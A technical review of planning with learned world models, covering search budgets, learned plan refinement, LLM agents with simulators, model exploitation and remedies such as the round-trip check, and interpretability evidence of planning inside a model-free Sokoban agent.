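Planners that search often use the same large budget for every task, such as the 9,000 rollouts per decision common among goal-image planners. Li and colleagues developed SufficientPlan to find out how much of that budget each planner needs. It starts with a small budget and runs the reduced and full planners on episodes with the same starting states and goals. If there is at least a 95% probability that the success rate has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points, it accepts the smaller budget. Otherwise it collects more episodes, up to 100, or tries a larger budget.

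They applied this to 16 combinations of world model and task, then tested each chosen budget on 100 new episodes. The tasks were Reacher, Push-T, moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube) and navigating between two rooms (TwoRoom). The table gives the chosen budget as a share of the full budget, followed by the success rates with the full and reduced budgets.

| World model | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom |
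|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 50% (85 → 88) | 13.3% (71 → 74) | 80% (82 → 82) | 30% (91 → 91) |
| Fast-LeWM | 26.7% (95 → 89) | 13.3% (68 → 73) | 80% (82 → 81) | 50% (94 → 94) |
| PRISM | 26.7% (88 → 89) | 6.7% (78 → 82) | – | – |
| C-JEPA | 26.7% (82 → 79) | 40% (82 → 85) | – | – |
| INTACT | 26.7% (95 → 94) | 3.3% (98 → 100) | 3.3% (85 → 100) | 3.3% (100 → 100) |

The planners needed 30% of the full budget on average. In 14 of the 16 cases, success on the new episodes was no more than 2 percentage points below the full planner's. The exceptions were Fast-LeWM and C-JEPA on Push-T, which lost 6 and 3 points. With 100 episodes and a success rate near 80%, the standard error is about 4 points, so most of the small gains and losses in the table could be due to chance.

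INTACT's rise from 85% to 100% on Reacher is much larger. INTACT's trained policy suggests actions, and a single round of 300 rollouts was enough on three of the four tasks. On Reacher, the later rounds may have moved the plan away from good suggestions. A learned policy thus seems to reduce the search a planner needs, as it does in MuZero.

No single budget would suit all of these planners, because one that is ample for INTACT on Cube would be far too small for LeWorldModel on Reacher. The smaller budgets also don't reproduce the full planner's actions. On Push-T, INTACT succeeded in 96% of the calibration episodes with either 2,400 or 9,000 rollouts but took different routes to the goal, so the smaller budget would have failed a test that required identical actions.

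Planning time falls less than proportionally with the number of rollouts, because a graphics processor evaluates many of them at once. Cutting PRISM's budget on Cube fifteenfold, from 9,000 rollouts to 600, reduced planning time per episode about threefold, from 34.3 to 10.9 seconds.

### Learning how to improve a plan

CEM improves a plan by trying hundreds of variations, whereas RP1, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, learns how to make the improvements. RP1 starts with a plan whose actions are all zero and rolls it out through the world model. A value function estimates how many steps the final state is from the goal, and the planner calculates how a small change to each action would affect that estimate. A network uses this information to propose a revised plan, and the process repeats.

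The network learns during training which changes lead to good final plans. Unlike ordinary gradient-based planning, it doesn't have to follow the gradient. The whole process takes 9 rollouts per decision, while CEM used 9,000 in the comparison.

The paper also tested CEM with two ways of scoring plans, goal distance and RP1's value function. These are the success rates with LeWorldModel:

| Task | CEM, goal distance | CEM, value function | RP1 |
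|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

In TwoRoom, changing the score raised CEM's success rate by almost 60 points without changing the search budget. Scoring states by their distance to the goal ranks those just across the wall from it too highly, and more search can't correct that. The paper proves that accurate prediction doesn't solve this problem either. Stretching the model's internal representation along one axis leaves its predictions equally accurate but can reverse which of two goals appears closer.

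On Reacher, however, the value function made CEM worse. RP1 used the same value function with a thousandth of the rollouts and did much better, so a more thorough search doesn't necessarily produce better plans when the score is flawed.

The success rates on Cube are inflated because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of episodes with goals 25 steps away. Of the remaining 44 percentage points, RP1 gained 83.4% and CEM with the value function gained 54.5%.

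The thousandfold difference in rollouts also overstates RP1's advantage. The paper took its competitors' rollout counts from earlier work and didn't test whether fewer would be enough. Li and colleagues found 1,200 rollouts sufficient for LeWorldModel on Cube, which would reduce the ratio to about 130, though their setup was different. L2O-MPC, a planner that learns to imitate a search requiring more computation, reached 92.7% on the long TwoRoom task with 256 rollouts. In planning time, RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM with one planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared a processor.

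RP1 moves much of the work of planning into training. It needs new training for every world model and every distance to the goal, while CEM can use a new model immediately. Training inside a fixed model also led RP1 to exploit the model's errors. On Cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would attach itself to a gripper that had missed it, and RP1 made plans that relied on this. Retraining the model on these failures, and then the planner on the corrected model, raised RP1's success rate on the nearer goals from 92.7% to 95.0%.

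### Searching further ahead

A planner can also use more computation by extending each rollout. *HaM-World* tested whether this helps by taking agents trained with a planning horizon of 6 steps and changing only the horizon, with the networks fixed.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
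| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long, and three of the four agents earned lower returns than at 6. In Finger, where a robotic finger spins an object, the return fell by 86%. The gains from longer horizons in Cartpole and Cheetah were around 7% and could be partly due to chance, because each task had only three training runs.

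The paper attributes the losses to prediction errors that build up along the rollout. This is plausible, since the model's error after 20 steps was several times its error after 5. But the planner drew the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, and a 20-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a 6-step one. Some of the loss may therefore come from sampling too few candidates for the longer plans. Raising the number of candidates along with the horizon would separate the two causes.

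The agents also did all their learning with a 6-step planner, which may have favoured short horizons. The pattern matches Jiang and colleagues' finding that planning works best at an intermediate horizon when the model is imperfect, although their agents shortened the horizon by discounting.

### Giving a language model a simulator

In all of these planners, a fixed procedure or a trained network decides what to simulate and how to use the result. An agent built on a large language model can instead have a simulator as a tool and decide when to consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested this setup with nine models that accept both text and images.

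The agents did four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For each task, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so it made no prediction errors. At every turn, the agent chose an action and decided whether to take it in the real environment or in the copy. Either way, the result went into its record of the episode.

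The researchers compared three modes. In the first, the agent was not told about the simulator. In the second, it could use the simulator at any time. In the third, its instructions required it to simulate actions before taking them. The table compares the first two modes and gives the share of episodes in which the agent used the optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Episodes with simulation |
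|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

When simulation was optional, only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, and their gains were so small that they could be due to chance. Six models got worse. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every episode and declined the most. When the agents had to simulate, average success fell on every task, and by more than when simulation was optional.

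Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about pictures and let them use a video generator as the simulator. Access to the generator barely changed their accuracy. GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it on more than a tenth of the questions. This result is weaker evidence about the agents, because the generator sometimes produced faulty images.

Because the simulator was exact, the failures must have come from how the agents used it. The paper identifies three kinds: choosing badly what to simulate, misreading the result, and not turning it into a steady course of action. Many agents planned repeatedly without making progress. Others simulated a single idea to confirm it, when they would have learned more by comparing several. GPT-4o labelled the causes, so the reported proportions are uncertain. Agents that called the simulator more also failed more often,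 but this may only be because they called it more on hard tasks.

The design of the test may also have contributed. In the published algorithm, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited number of turns, just as a real one does. An agent that checks every move could therefore run out of turns on a task it would otherwise have finished.

MuZero's search always compares several actions and uses the result in the same way. The experiment tested whether nine language models would do something similar without being trained to, and they mostly didn't. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have appeared since. The study left out Claude and Gemini because of their cost.

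### Letting a search procedure use the simulator

A positive result came later in 2026 from agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes away the agent's choice of when and how to simulate. At each turn, the agent's language model proposes several actions, such as a search query or a page to open. A second model predicts what each action would return, and a third scores how promising the agent's resulting position would be. The system carries out only the highest-scoring action and discards the predicted results, so the agent never treats them as evidence.

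The predictor was trained on 700,000 real tool calls and their responses, and the scorer on about a million partial histories of earlier attempts. Each partial history was labelled 0 if the attempt ended in a wrong answer, or 0.95ⁿ if it ended in a right answer n steps later, which is about 0.60 for ten steps. The scorer is therefore a value function with a discount factor of 0.95.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered 13.6% correctly on its own. With Seer, it answered 29.1% correctly when it proposed 4 actions per turn and 41.7% when it proposed 32. A 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 22.3% to 35.9% with 4 proposals and 50.5% with 32. The predictor and scorer each have 9 billion parameters, so they are larger than the smaller agent. But Seer also raised the score of a 397-billion-parameter agent from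 68.9% to 76.7% with 4 proposals.

The small agents needed training to benefit from predicting and scoring outcomes. When they used their own untrained language models to do this, their average accuracy over five benchmarks didn't improve. This agrees with what Qian and colleagues found.

To find out how much each part contributed, Zhou and colleagues built several versions of the system with 4 proposals per turn. These are the GAIA scores for three of the agents:

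| Version | 4B agent | 9B agent | 397B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 13.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Trained scorer, no predictions | 23.3% | 31.1% | 72.8% |
| Trained scorer, predicted responses (Seer) | 29.1% | 35.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained scorer, real responses to all proposals | 38.8% | 45.6% | 71.8% |

More than half of the 4B agent's gain came from a trained scorer choosing between proposals without any prediction. Predicting the responses added another 5.8 points, the largest gain from prediction among the eight agents tested. The scores are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so 5.8 points would be only six questions. But prediction improved the scores of seven agents and left the eighth unchanged, so it probably has a real but modest benefit. Zhou and colleagues note that WebDreamer, an earlier web agent that plans with predicted outcomes, showed a similar advantage over scoring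 actions directly.

The small agents did much better with real responses than with predicted ones, which suggests that a more accurate predictor would help them. But getting real responses requires the system to carry out every proposed action, which uses more resources and would defeat the purpose of planning if an action could do harm.

More proposals didn't always help. In 14 of 40 combinations of agent and benchmark, 32 proposals gave a lower score than some smaller number. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a wider choice gives the scorer more chances to overrate a bad action, much as in Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search. They compared the scorer's choices with those of GPT-5.5, which had the correct answers. With the 397B agent on GAIA, the two agreed 25% of the time with 4 proposals and 10% with 32. Random choices would agree about 25% and 3% of the time, so the fall in agreement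 doesn't by itself show that the scorer gets worse. The result with 4 proposals is more worrying because it is no better than chance, although several proposals may often be equally good.

Repeated attempts are an alternative to looking ahead. When the 9B agent answered each GAIA question four times and took the most common answer, it scored 35.9%, the same as Seer with 4 proposals. The repeated attempts needed far more real searches and page visits, while Seer needed more computation for its predictions. On XBench-DeepSearch, another set of research questions, Seer scored 47% and repeated attempts scored 38%.

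## Tests of whether plans work when carried out

Model exploitation arises because the planner selects plans by predicted score alone. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the planner keeps plans of both kinds, and a longer search finds more of both.

Suppose one action sequence in a thousand gets a near-perfect score because of a model error. A planner that draws 300 sequences at random has a 26% chance of drawing at least one of these, and the chance rises to 99.99% with 9,000 draws. The cross-entropy method (CEM) can worsen the problem because once it finds such a sequence, it samples more like it.

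*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the history of the term "exploitation", which became standard only after 2018. It defines exploitation as a value inversion, meaning roughly that the model ranks two options in the opposite order from the environment. Researchers have to carry out the plans to find such inversions.

### Plans that get worse as the search continues

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran released goal-image planners and executed the current plan after every iteration of the search, always from the same starting state. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM's world model, CEM's plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted goal distance kept falling over the first 30 iterations, but the true goal distance, measured from the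 image of where the agent ended up, began to rise after the 11th.

They then tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, some of them with MPPI, which weights sequences by score. For each one they counted the problems that the plan solved after at least one iteration, and how many of these the final plan failed. The losses were largest in these seven:

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by the final plan |
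|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) |

The other six combinations lost between 0% and 8%. This measure is a little harsh, because a plan that drifts in and out of the success zone counts as a loss if it ends outside. On Cube, CEM's final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier, but its overall success rate fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%.

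Tian and colleagues traced the results on Wall to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. DINO-WM's model therefore underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent, and CEM chooses actions that are too large. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82%. This error can't explain the losses on Reacher and Cube, which use other data.

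DINO-WM's standard settings for Wall stop each search after 10 iterations, before the decline begins, and let the agent replan. With those settings, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan. So although the fall to 39% shows that a long search can make a single plan worse, it doesn't measure how the planner performs in normal use.

### Why the predictions gave no warning

Tian and colleagues tested whether bad plans can be caught by looking for something odd in the model's predictions. They used problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had stopped working. They measured how often a warning score rated a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

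The predicted goal distance was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both. The best of several other scores based on the predictions reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. Checking for unusually large actions helped a little on Wall, where it reached 63%, but hardly at all on Cube.

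These scores fail because CEM selects plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal, and a goal image shows an ordinary scene. The predicted outcome of a failing plan therefore looks as realistic as that of a working one. The failing plan's actions don't lead to the predicted states, and a score based on only the states or only the actions will usually miss this.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

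Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, compares the two. They trained a small network on recorded data to infer the actions between two consecutive states. One step of these models covers a block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. For example, moving one unit right five times has the same result as moving five units right once and then waiting. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions.

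For every candidate plan, the planner compares this estimate with the plan itself:

mismatch = average over blocks of ‖sum estimated from the predicted states − sum in the plan‖²

If the actions in a block add up to 10, but the predicted states look like the result of actions that add up to 6, the mismatch for that block is 4 squared, or 16. The planner multiplies the average mismatch by a weight, adds it to the goal distance and ranks the candidates by the total.

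With the check, the success rate of CEM's final plan rose from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. Planning took at most 3.1% longer. The gain on Wall came without any correction to the faulty data. The success rate of MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall rose from 56% to 94%.

The check can also lower success rates. Among the planners that had lost few solved problems, JEPA-WM's rate fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T, and DINO-WM's fell from 100% to 92% on PointMaze. The check doesn't fully solve the problem of long searches either. When CEM ran for 60 iterations on Wall instead of 30, its success rate with the check fell from 76% to 65%, so some bad plans apparently pass it.

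### When more search helps

A longer search can also improve plans a great deal. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small CEM search (5 iterations of 64 sequences) with a large one (30 iterations of 300). These are the success rates with JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task:

| Task | Small search, one plan | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
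|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

This doesn't contradict the decline Tian and colleagues found, because comparing two search budgets can't reveal a peak between them. The smaller search was probably too small to find many good plans.

Zhang and Li also executed every sequence from the final iteration. After a small search on PointMaze, at least one sequence worked in 90.3% of episodes, but the one with the best score worked in only 56.2%. After a large search, the best-scored sequence worked in 75.7% of episodes and a randomly chosen one in 76.9%. The score had guided the search to a good region but did not help choose among the sequences there.

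Some failures occur because the search misses good plans, and a better search can fix these without changing the model. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, noticed that CEM draws the five actions in each block independently, so they partly cancel out. If each action has a spread of 1, their average has a spread of only 0.45, about half the spread of block averages in the training data. CEM therefore rarely tries a sustained movement in one direction. Yin and colleagues had it draw one action per block and repeat it five times.

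With the same three world models and the same number of rollouts, failures in 1,188 episodes fell from 135 to 61. The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures (38% at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty).

The same change caused model exploitation in another planner, NG. CEM executes the average of its best sequences, but NG executes the single sequence with the best score. Yin and colleagues compared them on 24 Push-T problems:

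| Planner and actions | Movements outside training range | Predicted goal distance | True goal distance | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, independent actions | 0% | 0.089 | 0.147 | 17 |
| CEM, repeated actions | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 |
| NG, independent actions | 5.6% | 0.123 | 0.278 | 11 |
| NG, repeated actions | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 |

With repeated actions, a single sequence can take the agent to states far from any in the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. NG picked such sequences, and the agent ended four times as far from the goal as predicted. Averaging seems to protect CEM, since one overrated sequence has limited influence on the result.

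### When goal distance is the problem

A plan can fail because the model predicts badly or because the planner measures progress badly. To separate these causes, Zhang and Li rescored the final sequences using the images the agent actually reached instead of the model's predictions. They measured the quality of the choice on a scale where 0 means always picking the best sequence and 1 means doing no better than picking at random. On PointMaze, using the real images lowered this number from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from the predictions. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, which means that a planner using goal distance would often choose badly even if every prediction were right.

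Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found an extreme case in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where CEM reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Poor prediction is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

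Goal distance hardly changed once the goal was far away. It averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart, then fell slightly to 19.9 for those more than 150 units apart. An agent far from its goal could therefore improve its score by moving further away.

Singh kept the world model and replaced goal distance with a network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images from the same recording. With this measure, CEM reached 98% of the distant goals. With a simpler measure, the straight-line distance between the agent's estimated position and the goal's, it reached 88%. Only the learned measure accounts for the wall between the rooms. For positions equally far apart, its estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them. RP1's value function, which also estimates the number of steps to the goal, had improved CEM's results on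 this task by a similar amount.

The repair was less successful on the weights released with LeWorldModel. The straight-line measure raised success on distant goals from 14% to 70%, but the learned measure raised it only to 34%. The released model predicts less accurately, so its predicted states differ more from the real images the network had learned from. Adding predicted states to the network's training reduced this mismatch, and the 34% result includes that change.

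These results all come from one simple environment, with one training run per model and 50 episodes per test. The distant goals are also unusual because no recording is longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps away has to come from an episode in which the policy that collected the data ran out of time.

### Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good planning

Developers often choose a world model by how accurately it predicts the next state. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same reproduction, compared three models on next-state prediction error and on planning. An error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

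| Model | One-step error | Success, goals 25 steps away | Success, goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

Planning worked better with more accurate models when goals were nearby, but the least accurate model did best by far when goals were distant. When agents had only 50 steps to reach a distant goal, those using the two more accurate models ended up further from it, on average, than agents acting at random.

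Researchers use the term "objective mismatch" for this gap between what a model learns to predict and what a planner needs. Accuracy may not explain the result here, because the early version used one image as context and the other two used three. Singh's later paper suggests another explanation. Across four models, success on distant goals tended to be higher when the measure of distance to the goal tracked real distance more closely. The most accurate model also reached 98% of the distant goals once it had a better measure, so its accuracy was not a handicap in itself.

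The choice of test matters just as much. The LeWorldModel paper reports in its appendix that its TwoRoom goals were 100 steps away, but the released code uses 25. Singh tested the released weights at both distances and got success rates of 14% at 100 steps and 84% at 25. Only the 25-step result is close to the published figure of about 87%.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero's model is also least reliable where the agent has little experience, although MuZero doesn't use goal distance. Jinke He and colleagues trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the model's predicted return for every short action sequence with the return in the real environment. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

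Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, especially in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what search can discover, because a planner won't choose a better policy if its model underestimates that policy's value.

Hamrick and colleagues had attributed some of MuZero's bad choices to its value network. To test the model by itself, He and colleagues removed the value network and scored states with random rollouts through the model. They also replaced the policy network's probabilities with equal ones, so that the search could explore freely. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided it again, the search beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy network favours actions that the agent often takes, and the model predicts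 the results of those actions best. The policy network therefore helps the search avoid some of the model's errors, as well as saving computation.

Averaging value estimates in the search tree also gives some protection against model errors. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states into pictures. The pictures became blurrier as the model predicted further ahead, sooner in Atari games than in Go and Gomoku (five in a row). But in Go, some value estimates were too high and others too low, so much of the error cancelled out when the search averaged them. In Pong, the errors tended to be in the same direction, and averaging didn't reduce them.

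Larger searches made MuZero stronger at Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations per move made it weaker at Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Guei and colleagues think accumulated errors may be the cause.

### Comparing the remedies

A common remedy is to train several models separately, as an ensemble, and have the planner average their predictions or penalize plans on which they disagree. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five models and raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. Disagreement is a poor warning when all the models make the same mistake, and these five probably learned from the same faulty positions.

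Averaging predicted returns over several dynamics networks and rollout lengths has worked well in robot simulations. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) added this to Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control (BMPC), a successor to TD-MPC2. It matched BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps, although other changes also contributed.

Penalties are harder to get right. Evers (2026), in a thesis also titled *EfficientTDMPC*, varied the disagreement penalty that an agent used when computing training targets. A moderate penalty helped a simulated humanoid walk and had mixed effects on a reaching task. Strong penalties made a simulated dog run worse. Hansen and colleagues had found TD-MPC2 similarly sensitive to the strength of its penalty. A strong penalty can discourage good actions just because the agent has rarely tried them.

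Training the model on the planner's own trajectories seems like the natural cure, since it supplies data exactly where the planner goes. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested it on DINO-WM with a planner that follows the slope of the score. They executed its plans in a simulator and added the results to the training data. They also tried adversarial training, which makes small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error, and trains the model to predict correctly despite them. These are the success rates:

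| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's trajectories | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |

The planner's trajectories helped only on PointMaze, while adversarial training improved results on all six simulated tasks in the study and needed no simulator. Agrawal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the score change more smoothly with the actions, so the planner was less likely to get stuck at a false optimum. The extra trajectories barely affected this smoothness. The finding may not apply to planners that work by sampling. RP1, which learns to revise its plans, did gain a little when its world model was retrained on its failures.

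The same study describes CEM as fairly robust to model errors, based on a measurement on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM with DINO-WM lost none of its solved problems on PointMaze, so this description need not conflict with the losses on Wall.

Designers can also restrict the search. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans close to the actions of an already trained policy, which reduces but doesn't eliminate exploitation. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to judge plans proposed by other means and makes only short corrections to them. Both approaches could miss a good plan that is far from the proposals.

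The simplest restriction is to keep every action within the range of the training data. Tian and colleagues found that this raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 52% on Wall but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range without the restriction. Most of the failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, which limits on individual actions cannot prevent.

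## Evidence of planning inside networks that have no explicit model

Most of the planners discussed so far have a world model that researchers can test separately. A model-free agent has only a network that turns observations into actions and, usually, an estimate of value. It can still make far-sighted choices by looking up learned values, as in the corridor example. It is less clear whether training on reward alone can also produce a network that works out a plan when it chooses an action.

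### What would count as planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, proposed using an agent's behaviour to judge whether it plans. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute before acting.

A network with a large stock of good rules of thumb might pass all of these tests. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside the network and set three conditions:

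1. The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

An agent can meet these conditions without a separate world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. The second condition is the hardest to establish, because a network could represent its own future moves without comparing alternatives, just as a commuter on a familiar route knows the next few turns without having compared any routes that morning.

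### An agent that does better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner with no target makes the level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on this game, using reward alone. DRC has no component designed for planning. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers at neighbouring squares. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, for nine rounds of updates, and carries the results over to the next move.

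After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of test levels. I2A, an agent that rolls out an explicit model for 15 steps, solved 84%. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more time to compute before moving. This raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network didn't show this improvement.

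In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version of the agent and found that waiting helps largely by preventing hasty moves. On levels that the agent could solve only after a six-step wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

The agent also learned to delay. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. Forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with a "stand still" action that had a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of the circling steps with standing still. The agent therefore seems to accept a small, certain loss for a better chance at the 10 points for finishing the level.

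### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and guessed that its plans might consist of two predictions for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction could be up, down, left, right or never.

They looked for the answers with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. It had 160 weights, 32 for each possible answer, so it could do little computation of its own to find the solution. These probes did far better than similar probes given the board as input, so the network's activity contains predictions of its own moves that a simple classifier can't extract from the board.

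The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one, or reassigned a box to a different target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

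To test whether the plans influence behaviour, they altered them. They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. At selected squares, they changed the internal activity g to

g′ = g + w

where w is the set of 32 probe weights for one answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained probes.

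| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, untrained | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better on average than the untrained ones at every layer, but the size of the gap is uncertain because results varied widely among the untrained probes. Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training. It began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well, which is consistent with planning.

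Their handmade levels were simple. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, with about 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they altered the network's activity to send a box in a particular direction, it went that way 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, the rate rose to 82.5%. The changes seemed to fail mainly when the new direction would have trapped the box. This is some evidence that the network evaluates moves, although a simple rule against pushing boxes against walls could produce much the same pattern.

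### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of this process from the network's weights. For each square, the three layers together hold 96 numbers, one per channel. The researchers found that 59 of these channels, which they named path channels, represent future movement. If the channel for "push right" is high at a square, a box that reaches the square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

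Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 channels had stored lowered it by 10.5%.

The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other weights extend each piece square by square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
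3. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the piece and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

The weights in the second stage encode where a push will leave the box, so they amount to part of a world model. The third stage is the clearest evidence that the network evaluates its plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through it. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same kind of change prevented the erasure in 85% of cases for the long-range channels and 49% for the short-range ones.

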